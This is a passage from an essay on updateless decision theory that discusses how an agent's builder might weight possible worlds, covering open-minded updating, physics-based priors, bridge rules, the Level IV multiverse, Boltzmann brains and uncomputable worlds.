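A normal predictor can also exploit open-mindedness. With a revised probability of 0.5, Alice will swerve once she becomes aware of crazy predictors. A normal predictor who foresees this will dare in order to make her aware of them, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. She could refuse to revise her plan whenever someone might exploit the revision, but here that means always daring, which she now values at −5. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always be both unexploitable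 and optimal by its revised prior, and they prefer optimality. A reader objected that revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* was that it gives up no expected value by the priors the agent now thinks it should have had.

An open-minded agent could therefore add P4 to its list and act as if P4 had always been there. A surprising observation can prompt this revision, but it doesn't determine what to add. Macé and colleagues assume that Alice thinks of crazy predictors when she sees her opponent dare. They note that she might instead have suspected that he had swerved and that she had misperceived it.

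The agent also needs a weight for the new program, and for this their model takes a theory of how to set priors as an input. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities fixed. If P4 gets 0.1, the weights of P1, P2 and P3 become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. The rule doesn't justify giving P4 0.1, and some philosophers reject even the fixed ratios, because a new possibility can be evidence about how the old ones compare. Pettigrew found that when the arguments for the standard response to new evidence are applied to new awareness, they support several different norms, some of which seem too weak and others too strong.

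De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the orthodox Bayesian theory. On this view, becoming aware of something means drawing finer distinctions among possibilities one already had. A builder might apply this to UDT by reserving a weight of 0.05 for "some other world" and later giving part of it to P4. This would answer the complaint that P4's weight came from nowhere. But until somebody writes P4, the agent has no program to examine for that other world, so it can't work out what returning Y or Z would do there.

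### Trouble with a complete list

Fixed weights can cause trouble even if nothing is missing from the list. Abram Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) describes an agent that initially gives itself a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. If the reward is $1 million, refusing Omega on Earth is worth $500,000 by the initial weights, while paying Omega is worth only half of $4,950. The agent therefore keeps refusing Omega on Earth, however much evidence it has that it isn't in Lizard World.

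The builder could leave Lizard World out, but an agent needs a broad prior to learn which of many possible worlds it is in, and a broad prior contains many equally odd worlds. A commenter replied that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, since someone might start out convinced that God will reward her after death for never eating apples. Demski answered that the problem is worse for UDT, because evidence can lower the probability a Bayesian gives a strange hypothesis, while an updateless agent keeps using its initial probability.

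One remedy is to let the cut-off date keep advancing without limit. At any moment, the agent would follow UDT with the prior it would have had after updating on everything up to that earlier date. If the cut-off were always a year behind, the agent would still pay Omega over a coin tossed last week but not over one tossed ten years ago.

Demski tests this idea with a variant of the mugging in which Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had fallen the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid. An ordinary UDT agent pays forever, because the offer is as good in the hundredth week as in the first, while an agent with a moving cut-off eventually stops. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, though one commenter saw nothing wrong with paying. Demski claims only that UDT can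 refuse to learn in ways that seem bad, not that rationality requires a moving cut-off.

The obvious objection is that an agent that expects to update later has a reason to rewrite itself now so that it won't. Demski replied that he knew of no proof that UDT agents would leave their own design alone either. That reply is weaker now, because *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) sketches basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. He also replied that an agent with a broad prior can see, as its builder can, that the prior contains a lot of nonsense, and this still seems to meet the objection.

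He also questions whether the builder knows her own prior. Suppose people have narrowed it down to two candidates, an AI could find out which is right, and acting on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic as judged by the correct one. We would surely want the AI to find out and switch to the correct prior. In this case, evidence that arrives after the AI is coded should change the weights, because it is evidence about which weights the builder should have written down.

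Demski's essay also suggests treating the weights as the outcome of a bargain between possibilities. In a toy case, you have $500 and Omega will ask for $100 five times over one toss. Instead of averaging your final wealth on the two sides of the coin, you choose the policy that makes the product of the two amounts largest:

| Times you pay | Wealth on the winning side | Wealth on the losing side | Product |
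|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay twice, where ordinary UDT would pay all five times. Demski turned the idea into a definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The builder divides the prior into hypotheses, and the agent picks the policy with the largest product of gains across them. The gain under each hypothesis is how much better the policy does there than simply updating would. This limits how much the agent can sacrifice under some hypotheses to do better under another. The method works badly if two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders, because no policy can then produce a gain under both. The product also includes only hypotheses that are already in the prior, so P4 would have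 no effect on the result.

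## What a theory of physics can supply

Physicists already know a lot about our world, so a builder might write their laws as a program and make it the only entry on the list. This would fit Dai's picture of the universe as a program with S running somewhere inside it. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026), which restates a close relative of UDT, also starts with a computable representation of the environment and searches for the policy that does best in it. To use physics this way, the builder has to turn the laws into a program, and the agent then has to find itself in that program.

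### From laws to a program

The laws of physics usually describe how one state of the world leads to the next, but don't specify the starting state. In *The Role of Physics in UDT*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Squark (2015), calls such a theory "incomplete" for an updateless agent's purposes. Completing it requires adding a probability measure over starting states, which she calls a "cosmology".

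Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of live and dead cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. A board of four cells by four has 65,536 possible starting states, and the rule allows all of them. Suppose two builders agree on the rule, but one makes each cell live at the start with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/10. The first gives the empty board a weight of 1/65,536, while the second gives it 0.9^16, or about 0.185, which is about 12,000 times as much.

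Cosmology may spare a builder from guessing the universe's initial conditions. Inflation is the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. According to Tegmark's *Parallel Universes* (2003), it generically predicts an infinite universe in which all initial conditions occur somewhere, and in which an identical copy of you exists about 10^(10^29) metres away. A builder who accepts this could write one program that contains all the initial conditions instead of choosing among them. But the agent's utility function would then need some way to weigh infinitely many regions against each other.

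The builder must also choose how to record the states. She can write 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, or the reverse, and the physics is the same. But U takes these records as its input, so a U written for one code gives nonsense with the other. This mismatch is easy to avoid if the same person chooses the code and writes U, and much harder if the agent discovers its physics after someone has written its utility function.

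### A quantum coin

The builder also has to choose how to treat chance. Suppose a device fires a photon at a half-silvered mirror and reports heads if the photon passes through and tails if it bounces back. Quantum mechanics gives each result a probability of 1/2 by the Born rule, which converts a quantum state into probabilities for measurement results. Only one result occurs on the Copenhagen interpretation, while both occur on the many-worlds interpretation, in separate branches of the universe.

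A builder who holds the Copenhagen view could write two programs, one for heads and one for tails, and give each a weight of 0.5. A builder who believes in many worlds could write a single program whose history contains both branches, each labelled 0.5.

Suppose the agent looks after the only copy of a manuscript and must choose one of two plans before the coin toss. The manuscript's survival adds 1 to the agent's utility. The first plan saves it only if the coin lands heads. The second saves it either way but subtracts 0.1 from the agent's utility.

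If U is a weighted sum, the agent values each outcome separately, multiplies each value by one half, and adds the results. The heads-only plan is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the other plan is worth 0.9. These values are the same whether the halves are weights on programs or on branches.

Now suppose the agent wants a copy of the manuscript to exist somewhere in reality, and doesn't care whether every branch has one. If both branches are real, the heads-only plan is certain to achieve this. If only one of the two programs is real, the same plan has an even chance of losing the manuscript altogether.

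| What the agent values | How the builder writes the coin | Save on heads only | Save either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy in each outcome, by weight | One program, two branches | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A copy in each outcome, by weight | Two programs | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A copy somewhere | One program, two branches | 1 | 0.9 |
| A copy somewhere | Two programs, as alternatives | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An agent with two programs doesn't have to choose as in the last row, because Dai's U can take both histories together. The builder could write a U that returns 1 if either history contains the manuscript, and the agent would then pick the heads-only plan. But she would be treating the two programs as parts of one reality. She can't test whether they are by tossing the coin many times, since she should expect about half heads either way.

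### If physics is not computable

Dai wrote about programs for simplicity, and meant the discussion to extend to universes that no program can compute. Nobody knows whether ours is one of them. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. Nearly twenty years later, in *Interesting problems*, Michael Nielsen wrote that he thought this was true of Newtonian physics, with some caveats. As far as he knew, it was still an open question for general relativity and the standard model of particle physics. He knew of no serious physical theory that had been shown to violate Deutsch's principle. The lack of a known violation is weaker evidence for the principle than it looks, because a theory that people can use to make predictions will probably be computable.

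A reader asked Nielsen whether a simulation that comes arbitrarily close to the truth should count. Such a simulation might be enough for an updateless agent if small errors in a history make only small differences to U, but it wouldn't be if U depended on whether some quantity is exactly zero.

In the comments on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an earlier post by Kosoy, she and Dai disagreed about how much any of this matters. She thought an agent could ignore uncomputable universes because the agent is computable and can't evaluate them directly. Her test case was an alien artifact that seems to be a halting oracle, a device that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary program can do for every case. We could check the artifact only against programs whose behaviour we can prove, so in her view the simplest hypothesis would be that its answers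 match what is provable from the standard axioms of mathematics.

Dai then supposed that the artifact always answers within a fixed time, and answers sensibly even on questions those axioms don't settle. He argued that as the tests accumulate, the artifact should look more and more like a real oracle, unless the agent initially gave that hypothesis a probability of zero. Kosoy replied that she would only suspect that the artifact was using a stronger set of axioms. Dai accepted that she might be right, but he wanted much stronger arguments before building that assumption into an AI that might be unable to reason its way out of it.

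His caution seems justified, because if the actual universe is uncomputable, a list made only of programs leaves it out, and the agent is in the same position as the one whose builder never listed P4. Dai suggested basing the weights on machines with access to an oracle, which would include some uncomputable worlds, but he didn't know how to make an agent care about all of them.

### Bridge rules

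Suppose the builder has dealt with all this and has a complete program for the physical world, written in terms of particles. Textbook models of AI keep the agent and its environment apart. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that calculating expected utility is no longer straightforward without this separation. The programs for Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging have a line that calls the agent by name, but a program for particles does not.

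One solution is to add a bridge rule, which connects the physical description with what the agent observes and does. Kosoy and Appel explain in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* why a standard AI needs one. The AI predicts its own observations, but the laws of physics alone don't predict what a particular camera will record. It needs a rule that translates quantum states into pixel values, and another that translates its commands into movements of a robot arm.

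These rules take many bits to describe. Physicists prefer simple theories, but in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that the translation from quantum fields to what a camera records is "something monstrous." She and Appel think it probably takes longer to describe than the laws of physics. Under the universal prior, a 1,000-bit rule divides the weight of the laws by 2^1000.

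The rules also make some absurd hypotheses look reasonable. Suppose a towel covers the camera and every pixel goes black. The agent might wonder whether the fine-structure constant, a basic number in physics, changes whenever this happens. A physicist would dismiss the idea because "this camera is covered" is extremely complicated to state in terms of particles, though it takes only a few bits in terms of pixels. The agent also starts out expecting to be a random clump of dust about as much as it expects to be a robot, because locating either one takes roughly the same amount of information.

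Kosoy and Appel argue that for practical learning methods, the time needed to learn a rule can grow much faster than the length of its description. An agent may therefore be slow to learn the right rule, even though a thousand bits isn't much data. In one of their examples, an agent has to guess a password and learns nothing from a wrong guess except that it was wrong. If the password is made of decimal digits, each extra digit multiplies the number of possibilities by ten.

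### Does UDT put the agent outside the world?

Yudkowsky thought UDT had the same trouble. In a LessWrong discussion, he complained that UDT, as then formulated, divided the universe into an environment and an algorithm inside a "Cartesian bubble". He remembered a version in which the program for the universe takes the agent's program as an argument. Whoever writes such a universe program must already have decided which part of the universe is the agent.

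Dai was puzzled because he had designed UDT to avoid this kind of dualism. Slepnev replied that for several years people had been discussing a version in which neither the universe nor the agent takes an argument, as in *Controlling Constant Programs*. The agent knows its own source code and the universe's, but it doesn't know in advance which part of the universe it is. Someone could even scramble the universe's code so that copies of the agent are hard to pick out.

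*Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the universe as running S as a subroutine. Yudkowsky thought this suggested discrete copies of S embedded in a larger computation, whereas his own theory also covered parts of the world that only correlate with the agent. Dai answered that he had never meant to require discrete copies. He had used the description to explain how to treat physical consequences as logical ones, and the same post allows for looser links.

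Slepnev also explained how an agent could find itself without a bridge rule. In his example, the world program is a cellular automaton (a grid of cells like the Game of Life). The automaton contains a computer, which runs an operating system, which runs the agent. The agent has never heard of transistors, but it has a description of itself, in some high-level programming language, as a program with inputs and outputs. Like Nesov's agent, it looks for proofs of how its choice affects the world program. In the process, it notices that certain events in the automaton can be interpreted as inputs and others as outputs. It then proves that these outputs depend on these inputs in the same way as in its description of itself.

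If there are several copies of the agent, it can find them all and coordinate what they do. Dai endorsed this account.

The agent derives the connection between physics and its own computation from a program it already has. The builder doesn't have to add the connection as a separate hypothesis, so the connection doesn't lower the program's weight. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's objection, which applies only to the version he remembered.

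But the answer needs a test for when a physical process computes S, and Slepnev's account relies heavily on the phrase "can be interpreted as". Suppose S returns "left" on the input "red" and "right" on the input "green". Someone could interpret one o'clock on a wall clock as "red", two o'clock as "left", three o'clock as "green" and four o'clock as "right". The clock would then seem to compute S, but whoever chose this interpretation had to know S's answers already. Slepnev's agent wouldn't treat the clock as computing S, because supposing that S returns "right" on "red" implies nothing new about the clock.

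The same strictness could also stop the agent from recognising its own computer. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the machine, the machine doesn't always return what S returns, and the agent can't prove that it does. The agent could look for a weaker statement about what the machine returns when it is working properly, but somebody would have to define "working properly" in terms of particles.

Requiring an exact self-description is also demanding. One participant said that people can find themselves in a model of the world with only a vague and partly false idea of what they are. Slepnev agreed that an AI should ideally be able to do this too, but said nobody yet knew how to do it mathematically.

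### Physics as a shortcut

So far, the builder has written the physics into the list before switching the agent on. A real agent would probably discover much of its physics afterwards, and UDT has no way to add the discovery to the list. Kosoy's 2015 post explains how the agent could still use what it discovers.

Her agent's worlds are all the infinite sequences of binary digits. The universal prior gives them their weights, and the utility function U assigns a value to each. The value of a policy π is

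V(π) = E[average of U over all sequences | the agent follows π],

where E stands for the agent's best estimate, given that it can't do all the mathematics. No theory of physics appears in this formula.

Suppose the agent's observations lead it to a theory T. To keep things simple, Kosoy considers only what the agent should do in universes where it makes those observations. (A full UDT agent would have to choose for all universes at once.) The naive approach is to replace the enormous average with a much smaller one:

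V(π) ≈ C + E[average of U over the histories of T | the agent follows π].

Here C covers all the universes in which T is false. The approximation assumes that the agent's policy makes no difference in those universes, so C is the same for every policy and the agent can ignore it. The agent then only has to do an ordinary calculation about the world that T describes. The drawback is that it will overlook any predictor in the other universes who would have rewarded it for a different policy.

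Another reason Kosoy rejects the naive formula is that T may encode the universe as a string of digits differently from the way U was written to read it. Suppose U rewards gliders, which are patterns of five live cells that travel across the Game of Life board, and reads 1 as a live cell. T describes the Game of Life correctly but writes 0 for a live cell. In T's code, a three-by-three patch containing a glider might be 101110000, which U reads as four live cells that don't form a glider. U finds no gliders under any policy, so the agent has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

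The original average over all sequences didn't have this fault, because it included the same histories in every possible code. Kosoy therefore puts the codes back. She takes a set of short, fast programs g that convert one code into another, including one that changes nothing. If a program g is L bits long, the universal prior gives the converted histories about 1/2^L of the original weight. The corrected formula is roughly

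V(π) ≈ C + Σ 2^(−length of g) × E[average of U(g(x)) over the histories x of T | the agent follows π],

where the sum runs over all the programs g.

In the glider example, suppose the program that swaps 0 and 1 is 12 bits long. Applying this program to T's histories gives them a value of 0.5 under one policy and 0.2 under another. The program that changes nothing contributes zero to both policies. The swap contributes 0.5/4,096 to the first and 0.2/4,096 to the second, so the agent chooses the first. Dividing by 4,096 makes both numbers tiny but doesn't affect which is larger.

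Squark presents this as a plausible approximation and doesn't prove it. The conversion programs must use so little compute that the agent can treat it as negligible, yet there must be enough of them to include the right one. A wrong program could also outweigh the right one. If a 10-bit program happened to find gliders in some irrelevant process, and favoured the second policy by the same 0.3, it would count four times as much as the swap and reverse the choice.

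If the approximation works, the agent can benefit from physics without changing its list. The full sum is too large to compute, but a theory helps the agent find the part where its choice makes a difference. The sum was defined before the agent observed anything. The worlds in it come from the decision to include every binary sequence, and their weights come from the universal prior.

### Beliefs about physics and computations together

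The 2015 post leaves out bridge rules, which Kosoy planned to cover in a sequel. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory she and Appel later published, takes up the problem. In this theory, each hypothesis has its own set of possible physical states, and consists of a joint belief about those states and about what every program outputs. If a computer is running a program, for example, beliefs about the number on its screen should go together with beliefs about the program's output. (The "infra" part means that a hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions, and the agent judges its policies by the worst case in the set.)

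A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's output. Suppose a hypothesis gives a lamp a 0.9 chance of being lit if a program outputs 1, and a 0.3 chance if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "lit" and 0.1 for "unlit", so there is at most a 0.4 chance that the universe isn't running the program. If the distributions didn't overlap, the universe would certainly be running it. The agent applies this test to its own code. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if, under that hypothesis, the physical world would differ depending on what the agent's program returns for the input "red room".

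This supplies the test that Slepnev's answer needed, and it allows for unreliable hardware because its results can be probabilities. However, the test can only establish that the universe runs a program, never that it doesn't, since a closer look might always reveal more programs. Kosoy and Appel found that, as a result, the agent can never count the running of additional programs as a loss, so a selfish agent has to treat its own death as the worst possible outcome. They call this "an odd state of affairs" and note that people can apparently imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing.

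The treatment of chance still depends on an assumption, the Born rule. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* starts from this rule and arrives at a form of many worlds, in which several branches can each contain the agent. A policy's expected loss can differ from its expected loss under the Copenhagen interpretation, but events that are very unlikely under one interpretation remain unlikely under the other.

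The agent also needs hypotheses to test. Kosoy told Filan that these should come from a simplicity prior resembling Solomonoff's, which she and Appel had not yet defined explicitly for their theory. The bridge transform can locate the agent in any world the prior includes, but it does not affect which worlds those are.

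## Putting every program on the list

A builder worried about omitting the actual world can put every possible world on the list. Dai recommends this in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where he makes the Level IV multiverse the default for a general decision theory. The term comes from Max Tegmark, who proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. On this hypothesis, a universe that follows the rules of the Game of Life is as real as ours.

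Dai gives two reasons for this default. One is that nobody can rule out Tegmark's hypothesis, and if it is true, an agent with a shorter list ignores things that exist. The other is that we may care about some mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. For example, someone might think it bad that a certain program contains a mind in pain, even if no machine ever runs the program. This reason applies only to people who have such preferences, and many would say they don't.

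The agent would then "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. For example, it can affect how programs that contain S run, but not whether 7 is prime.

A builder who believes in a single universe still can't easily leave other programs off the list, because that universe might itself be a program that runs every other program. It could run the first program for one step, then the first two for a step each, then the first three, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. The instructions for this are short, so a prior that favours short programs gives such a universe considerable weight.

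If our world is computable, a complete list includes P4, the program that the builder in the earlier example forgot. But it also includes No-mega, Lizard World and every other program. Suppose that in one program returning Y is worth 10 and returning Z is worth 4. The list also contains a version of that program with the two answers swapped, so that Y is worth 4 and Z is worth 10. If the two programs have equal weight, both answers total 14, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If the swap makes the second program eight bits longer and each extra bit halves a program's weight, the original has 256 times as much weight. With the original's weight set to 1, Y then totals about 10.02 and Z about 4.04.

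In early 2010, a critic of Dai's proposal imagined a structure in which every possible consequence follows from every action. An agent in it would have to choose at random, and the critic thought that the Level IV multiverse was much the same except for the weights. The reply was that weights are enough for rational decision-making. That seems correct, but it makes the agent's choices depend on the weights far more than they did with a short list.

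### Nesov's objection

When Dai described the complete list to Drescher in February 2010, he also pointed Drescher to a critique by Nesov. Nesov thought it a mistake to define preferences over all mathematical structures because nobody can say what "all mathematical structures" includes. Any foundation for mathematics covers only part of the mathematics people could invent. For philosophical background, Nesov cited Steve Awodey, who argues against giving mathematics a single foundation.

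Dai had suggested expressing the agent's preferences as a utility function over combinations of sentences in a formal set theory. The standard axioms of set theory leave some sentences undecided, such as the claim that there is an infinite set larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. A builder could add this claim or its negation as an axiom, and the two resulting theories would describe different structures. She could include both theories, but each would leave further sentences undecided, and she would never reach a theory that covers everything.

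Dai conceded that his phrase glossed over some problems in the philosophy of mathematics, and said he sympathised with views like Awodey's. Nesov suggested that only the process of discovery can completely define the mathematics we might someday encounter. He added that someone who captured that process might need nothing else. On Nesov's view, the list comes from the agent that does the discovering rather than from mathematics.

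Nesov's objection is much weaker against a list of every program. Once the builder picks a programming language, she can list all its programs in order of length. All general-purpose languages can express the same computations, so her choice of language doesn't affect which worlds the list includes.

She can't remove the programs that do nothing from the list, because no general method can identify them. A program that has run for a million years without printing anything may still print something later. For the same reason, she can calculate a program's weight from its length but can't generally compute the total weight of a history, which depends on every program that produces it.

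### The choice of language

Any set of weights on an infinite list has to favour short programs eventually. If the weights add up to 1, at most a hundred programs can have a weight of 0.01 or more, and at most a million can have a weight of one millionth or more. Beyond some length, then, every program has a weight below whatever figure one names. But this is a very loose requirement. A builder could give longer programs more weight than shorter ones for as long a stretch as she liked, provided that the weights fell in the end. The universal prior's rule that each extra bit halves the weight needs some further defence. (Even with this rule, the expected utility may fail to converge if utilities can grow without limit.)

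The rule also depends on the programming language, or equivalently on the choice of universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Any universal machine can imitate another with a translator program. If the translator is K bits long, switching from one machine to the other can lower a world's weight by a factor of up to about 2^K.

This does little harm in ordinary prediction, because a poor choice of machine causes at most about K extra mistakes before the evidence corrects it. Kosoy similarly said, in the comments on her *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, that such differences become negligible for agents with a lot of evidence. A commenter replied that the factor here applies to utilities, which one can't get evidence for or against in the same way.

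The commenter is right about the cases that distinguish an updateless agent from an ordinary one. In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent should refuse to pay if the losing run counts more than 100 times as much as the winning run. Suppose the two runs have equally long descriptions in one language, but in another the winning run takes seven more bits. There the losing run counts 128 times as much, so the agent refuses, and later evidence can't correct the weights. With a difference of six bits, the losing run would count only 64 times as much, and the agent would pay.

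### Boltzmann brains

So far the weights have applied to whole programs, but one program may contain a universe that lasts forever. Random motion in such a universe would occasionally assemble particles into a working brain with false memories, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. However rarely this happens, an infinite future could contain infinitely many of them, whereas ordinary observers may live only during a limited early period.

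Boltzmann brains are a familiar problem for theories in which a great deal exists. In a comment collected in *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga objects that Tegmark's theory predicts that most observers are Boltzmann brains. He denies that an observer must find itself inside a structure capable of hosting life.

An updateless agent doesn't have to ask how likely it is to be a Boltzmann brain. But if its utility function counts observers' experiences equally wherever they occur, almost everything it cares about will happen to Boltzmann brains. Some of these brains will also run S on the agent's exact input X, in surroundings where the output could lead to anything. Dai told Drescher that these places presumably have very low weights, so an AI wouldn't care much about them. This requires the weights to differ between places within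 a single program, as well as between programs.

The universal prior can give different weights to moments in the same history. Picking out one moment takes the program plus an address for the moment, and each bit of the address halves the moment's weight. The trillionth second, about 31,700 years after the start, has a short address because "one trillion" is short. A typical second from about the same date takes around 40 bits. If the round number takes 10 bits, the trillionth second gets 2^30 times as much weight as the typical one, or about a billion times.

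This keeps Boltzmann brains from dominating, since most of them have extremely long addresses. But it also seems to make a person who happens to live in the trillionth second matter a billion times as much as most people born in the same century. When Dai described a similar scheme earlier, Yudkowsky found it very suspicious that later events should have less reality just because they take more information to locate.

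### How much a finite being can care

Kosoy didn't find it suspicious. In her 2015 exchange with Dai, she argued that without some penalty for distant places, Boltzmann brains would dominate our utility. She also thought nobody has to add the penalty by hand. A portion of a universe can be treated as a universe itself, and programs that produce only that portion are already on the list.

Dai agreed that some penalty was necessary but asked why it should be this one. He wasn't sure that, in a universe with infinite time, he should care much more about remote periods with simple dates than about others equally remote. He thought it plausible that the Solomonoff measure only limits how much he can care about each part of the multiverse, because he is a being of finite complexity, and doesn't determine how much he should care.

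A standard property of the universal prior makes this suggestion precise. Suppose that a 100-bit program can compute how much someone cares about each world. Then she can't give any world more than about 2^100 times the weight that the universal prior gives it. The property sets no minimum, so she can give a simple world no weight. She could also care equally about each of the first trillion seconds, since that pattern is easy to describe, but not about every second of an infinite future, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity.

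Kosoy then offered a picture in which the measure is more than a limit. In this picture, the Level IV multiverse is a universal machine that runs on random bits and prints out universes. Stretches of history that are easy to locate would often appear at the beginning of the output, so they would exist in more copies. Dai answered that this would make sense if reality literally consisted of an infinite array of such machines, but asked how we could know which universal machine they were.

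Dai's argument is stronger. Kosoy's picture explains why someone who already accepts the measure should expect it to favour simple addresses, but it gives no reason to believe in the array of machines. But Dai offered no other weighting, and said the Solomonoff measure seemed plausible to him in this role only because there were no good alternatives. His ceiling also leaves a builder an enormous range of weights to choose from.

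### Worlds that no program computes

Listing every program still leaves out any world that no program can compute. Kosoy accepts this because she thinks only computable objects exist at the fundamental level, and the rest are imaginary structures that come from manipulating symbols. Dai replied that many mathematicians seem to think they are studying something real even when they study uncomputable things.

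Kosoy had suggested that the alien artifact was using stronger axioms. Dai pointed out that a device relying on a formal theory would fail to answer for some programs, and that this artifact never does. Enough testing should therefore rule out every simple theory. Kosoy first objected that people can never know which questions an unknown theory fails to settle, but she then dropped this objection and put forward a theorem.

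The theorem is about infinite sequences of binary digits, such as the artifact's answers for all programs in order. Kosoy calls a sequence x a testable hypothesis if some program can read any sequence y, digit by digit, and produce a series of probabilities that y is x. The probabilities must approach 1 if y is x and 0 otherwise. She claimed that every testable x is computable.

She didn't spell out the proof, but it can go like this:

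1. If y is x, there is some stage N after which the probability always stays above one half.
2. If y is any other sequence, the probability falls below one half at some stage after N.
3. To find the first digit of x, run the test on the sequences that begin with 0 and on those that begin with 1, and discard a sequence whenever its probability falls below one half after stage N.
4. Each stage of the test reads only finitely many digits, so it discards whole families of sequences at once. It follows that every sequence with the wrong first digit is gone after a finite time.
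5. The surviving first digit is the correct one. Repeating the procedure gives the second digit, the third and so on, so a program can compute x.

A halting oracle's correct answers form an uncomputable sequence, so by the theorem no test can converge on the conclusion that the artifact is a true oracle while rejecting every alternative. Dai's tests could still count against one simple theory after another.

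Even so, the theorem concerns what an agent could confirm, and an updateless agent's list can include worlds it couldn't confirm. The theorem therefore doesn't show that uncomputable worlds can be left off the list. If an uncomputable world could contain people, a builder might reasonably want the agent to care about them even though no test could identify their world.

Dai also worried that a computable agent has to make decisions that depend on uncomputable questions. For example, it might have to decide whether to spend resources on a search without knowing whether the search will ever end. Kosoy answered that, with the kind of utility function she had proposed, the agent only needs to know whether the search will succeed within some finite time, because a later success wouldn't justify the resources spent. This handles many practical cases, but it restricts what the agent is allowed to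 value.

No list P1, P2, P3, … can contain every world, even if its programs run on the oracle machines that Dai suggested, because there are more infinite sequences of digits than whole numbers.

### One number or two

Kosoy answered the question of which machine to use by saying that only the product of weight and utility has meaning, a view the mathematician Scott Garrabrant had defended. Higher utilities in a world can make up for a lower weight, so a change of machine can be redescribed as a change in what the agent values.

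Suppose an agent can secure a benefit in either of two worlds, but not in both. Here are two descriptions of the agent:

| | Weights of the two worlds | Value of the benefit in each | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Second description | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

In the first description, the agent values the benefits equally and gives the first world four times the weight. In the second, it weights the worlds equally and values the benefit in the first world four times as much. Both descriptions imply that it will choose the first world, and they imply the same decision about every trade. For example, gaining one benefit in the first world by giving up three in the second yields a net gain of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 under either description. The agent's choices between the two worlds therefore cannot show which description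 is correct.

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Leonard Savage's theory, the best-known method for working out people's probabilities from their choices, assumes that a prize is worth the same to a person whatever happens. Robert Aumann challenged him with the case of a man whose beloved wife needs a dangerous operation. Suppose the man prefers a bet that pays $100 if she lives to one that pays $100 if she dies. He may think she will probably live, or he may think her chances are even but expect to have little use for money without her.

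With people, one can often find a prize whose value doesn't change much, or ask them what they expect. For an agent that cares about every program, it isn't clear what the constant prize would be, since most programs contain no money and nobody to spend it. A builder could instead adopt a convention, such as that the best and worst histories of each world always differ in value by 1. If the single benefit is all that is at stake in each world, this convention turns the second description into the first. But the convention is itself a judgment about value, because it makes the difference between the best and worst histories the same size in a world of a trillion people as in a world with a single mouse.

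Kosoy didn't think the weights disappear altogether. If utilities can take any form within fixed bounds, the Solomonoff factor still determines how quickly the product must shrink as worlds get more complex. If the utility function must also be computable, she thought the extra importance of easily definable places can't be removed.

### Must a world be real to matter?

Many people will reject this approach at the outset because they think that some programs are run and others are not, and that only what happens in a real world matters. McAllister held the first half of this view when he discussed UDT with Nesov in 2010. He said that the universe is not just an algorithm but the implementation of one, and that not all algorithms are run. Nesov objected that a decision algorithm can care only about things accessible in its mind, and that the actual world is not one of them. McAllister didn't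 try to defend his position there, and they took the question no further.

Nesov's objection seems too quick. A mother has only an idea of her child in her mind, but she wants the actual child to be safe. In the same way, an agent's code could describe a preference about whichever program is real, even though the agent can't tell which one that is.

A builder who shares McAllister's view can still list every program as a candidate for the real world. Each program's weight is then her probability that it is real. If the agent values each world separately, its choices may be exactly those of an agent that cares about all the programs. The two agents' choices can differ when the value of something in one world depends on what exists in another, as with the agent that wanted a copy of the manuscript to exist somewhere. She will also reject Dai's suggestion that structures might matter without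 existing.

The critic who imagined every consequence following from every action made the strongest case against the other view. To him, it seemed like a game of make-believe to decide that everything exists, invent a measure of how real each part is, and then act on that measure. If weights are a matter of choice, a theist could give weight only to worlds that contain a god, and would then be right to pray. The critic admitted that disliking this conclusion didn't make it false.

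Nesov replied that nobody chooses a prior in this way. A prior is part of the program one already is, and one can't change it by deciding to. Ordinary believers and atheists share roughly the same prior, so at least one side has reasoned from it incorrectly. Only a very strange mind, which no argument or evidence could convert, would have a prior that made the theist's conclusion correct.

This is a reasonable answer about human believers, but it doesn't help a builder, because she does choose the weights in her agent's code. If she gives weight only to worlds with a god, her agent will pray, and it won't be making a mistake by its own standards.

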